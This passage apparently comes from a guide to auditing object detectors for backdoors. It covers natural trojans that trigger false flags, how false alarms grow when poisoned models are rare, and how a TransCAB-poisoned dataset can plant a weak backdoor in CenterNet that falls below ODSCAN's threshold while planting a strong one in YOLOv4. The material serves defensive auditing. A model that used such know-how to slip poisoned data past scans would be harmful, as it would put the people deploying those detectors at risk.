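A scan can flag a detector that nobody has attacked. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts learned from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these just like a planted backdoor, so they are worth fixing, but they aren't evidence that a supplier tampered with anything.

False alarms also matter more when poisoned models are rarer than in a competition where half of the models are poisoned. If ODSCAN had the same detection and false-alarm rates as on the public detectors, and only 10 of 1,000 detectors had a backdoor, about one in seven of the detectors it flagged would be poisoned.

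A clean verdict, however, applies only to the model tested. The 20 *TransCAB* images that planted a strong backdoor in YOLOv4 produced one in CenterNet that worked only 36% of the time. That is below ODSCAN's 60% threshold, so ODSCAN would probably pass the CenterNet detector. An owner who took this to mean the dataset was clean might train a YOLOv4 detector on it and get the strong backdoor. It is safer to scan the type of detector that will be used and to repeat the scan after retraining. Some backdoors become active only after training data is deleted, so a model also needs a new audit after any deletion.
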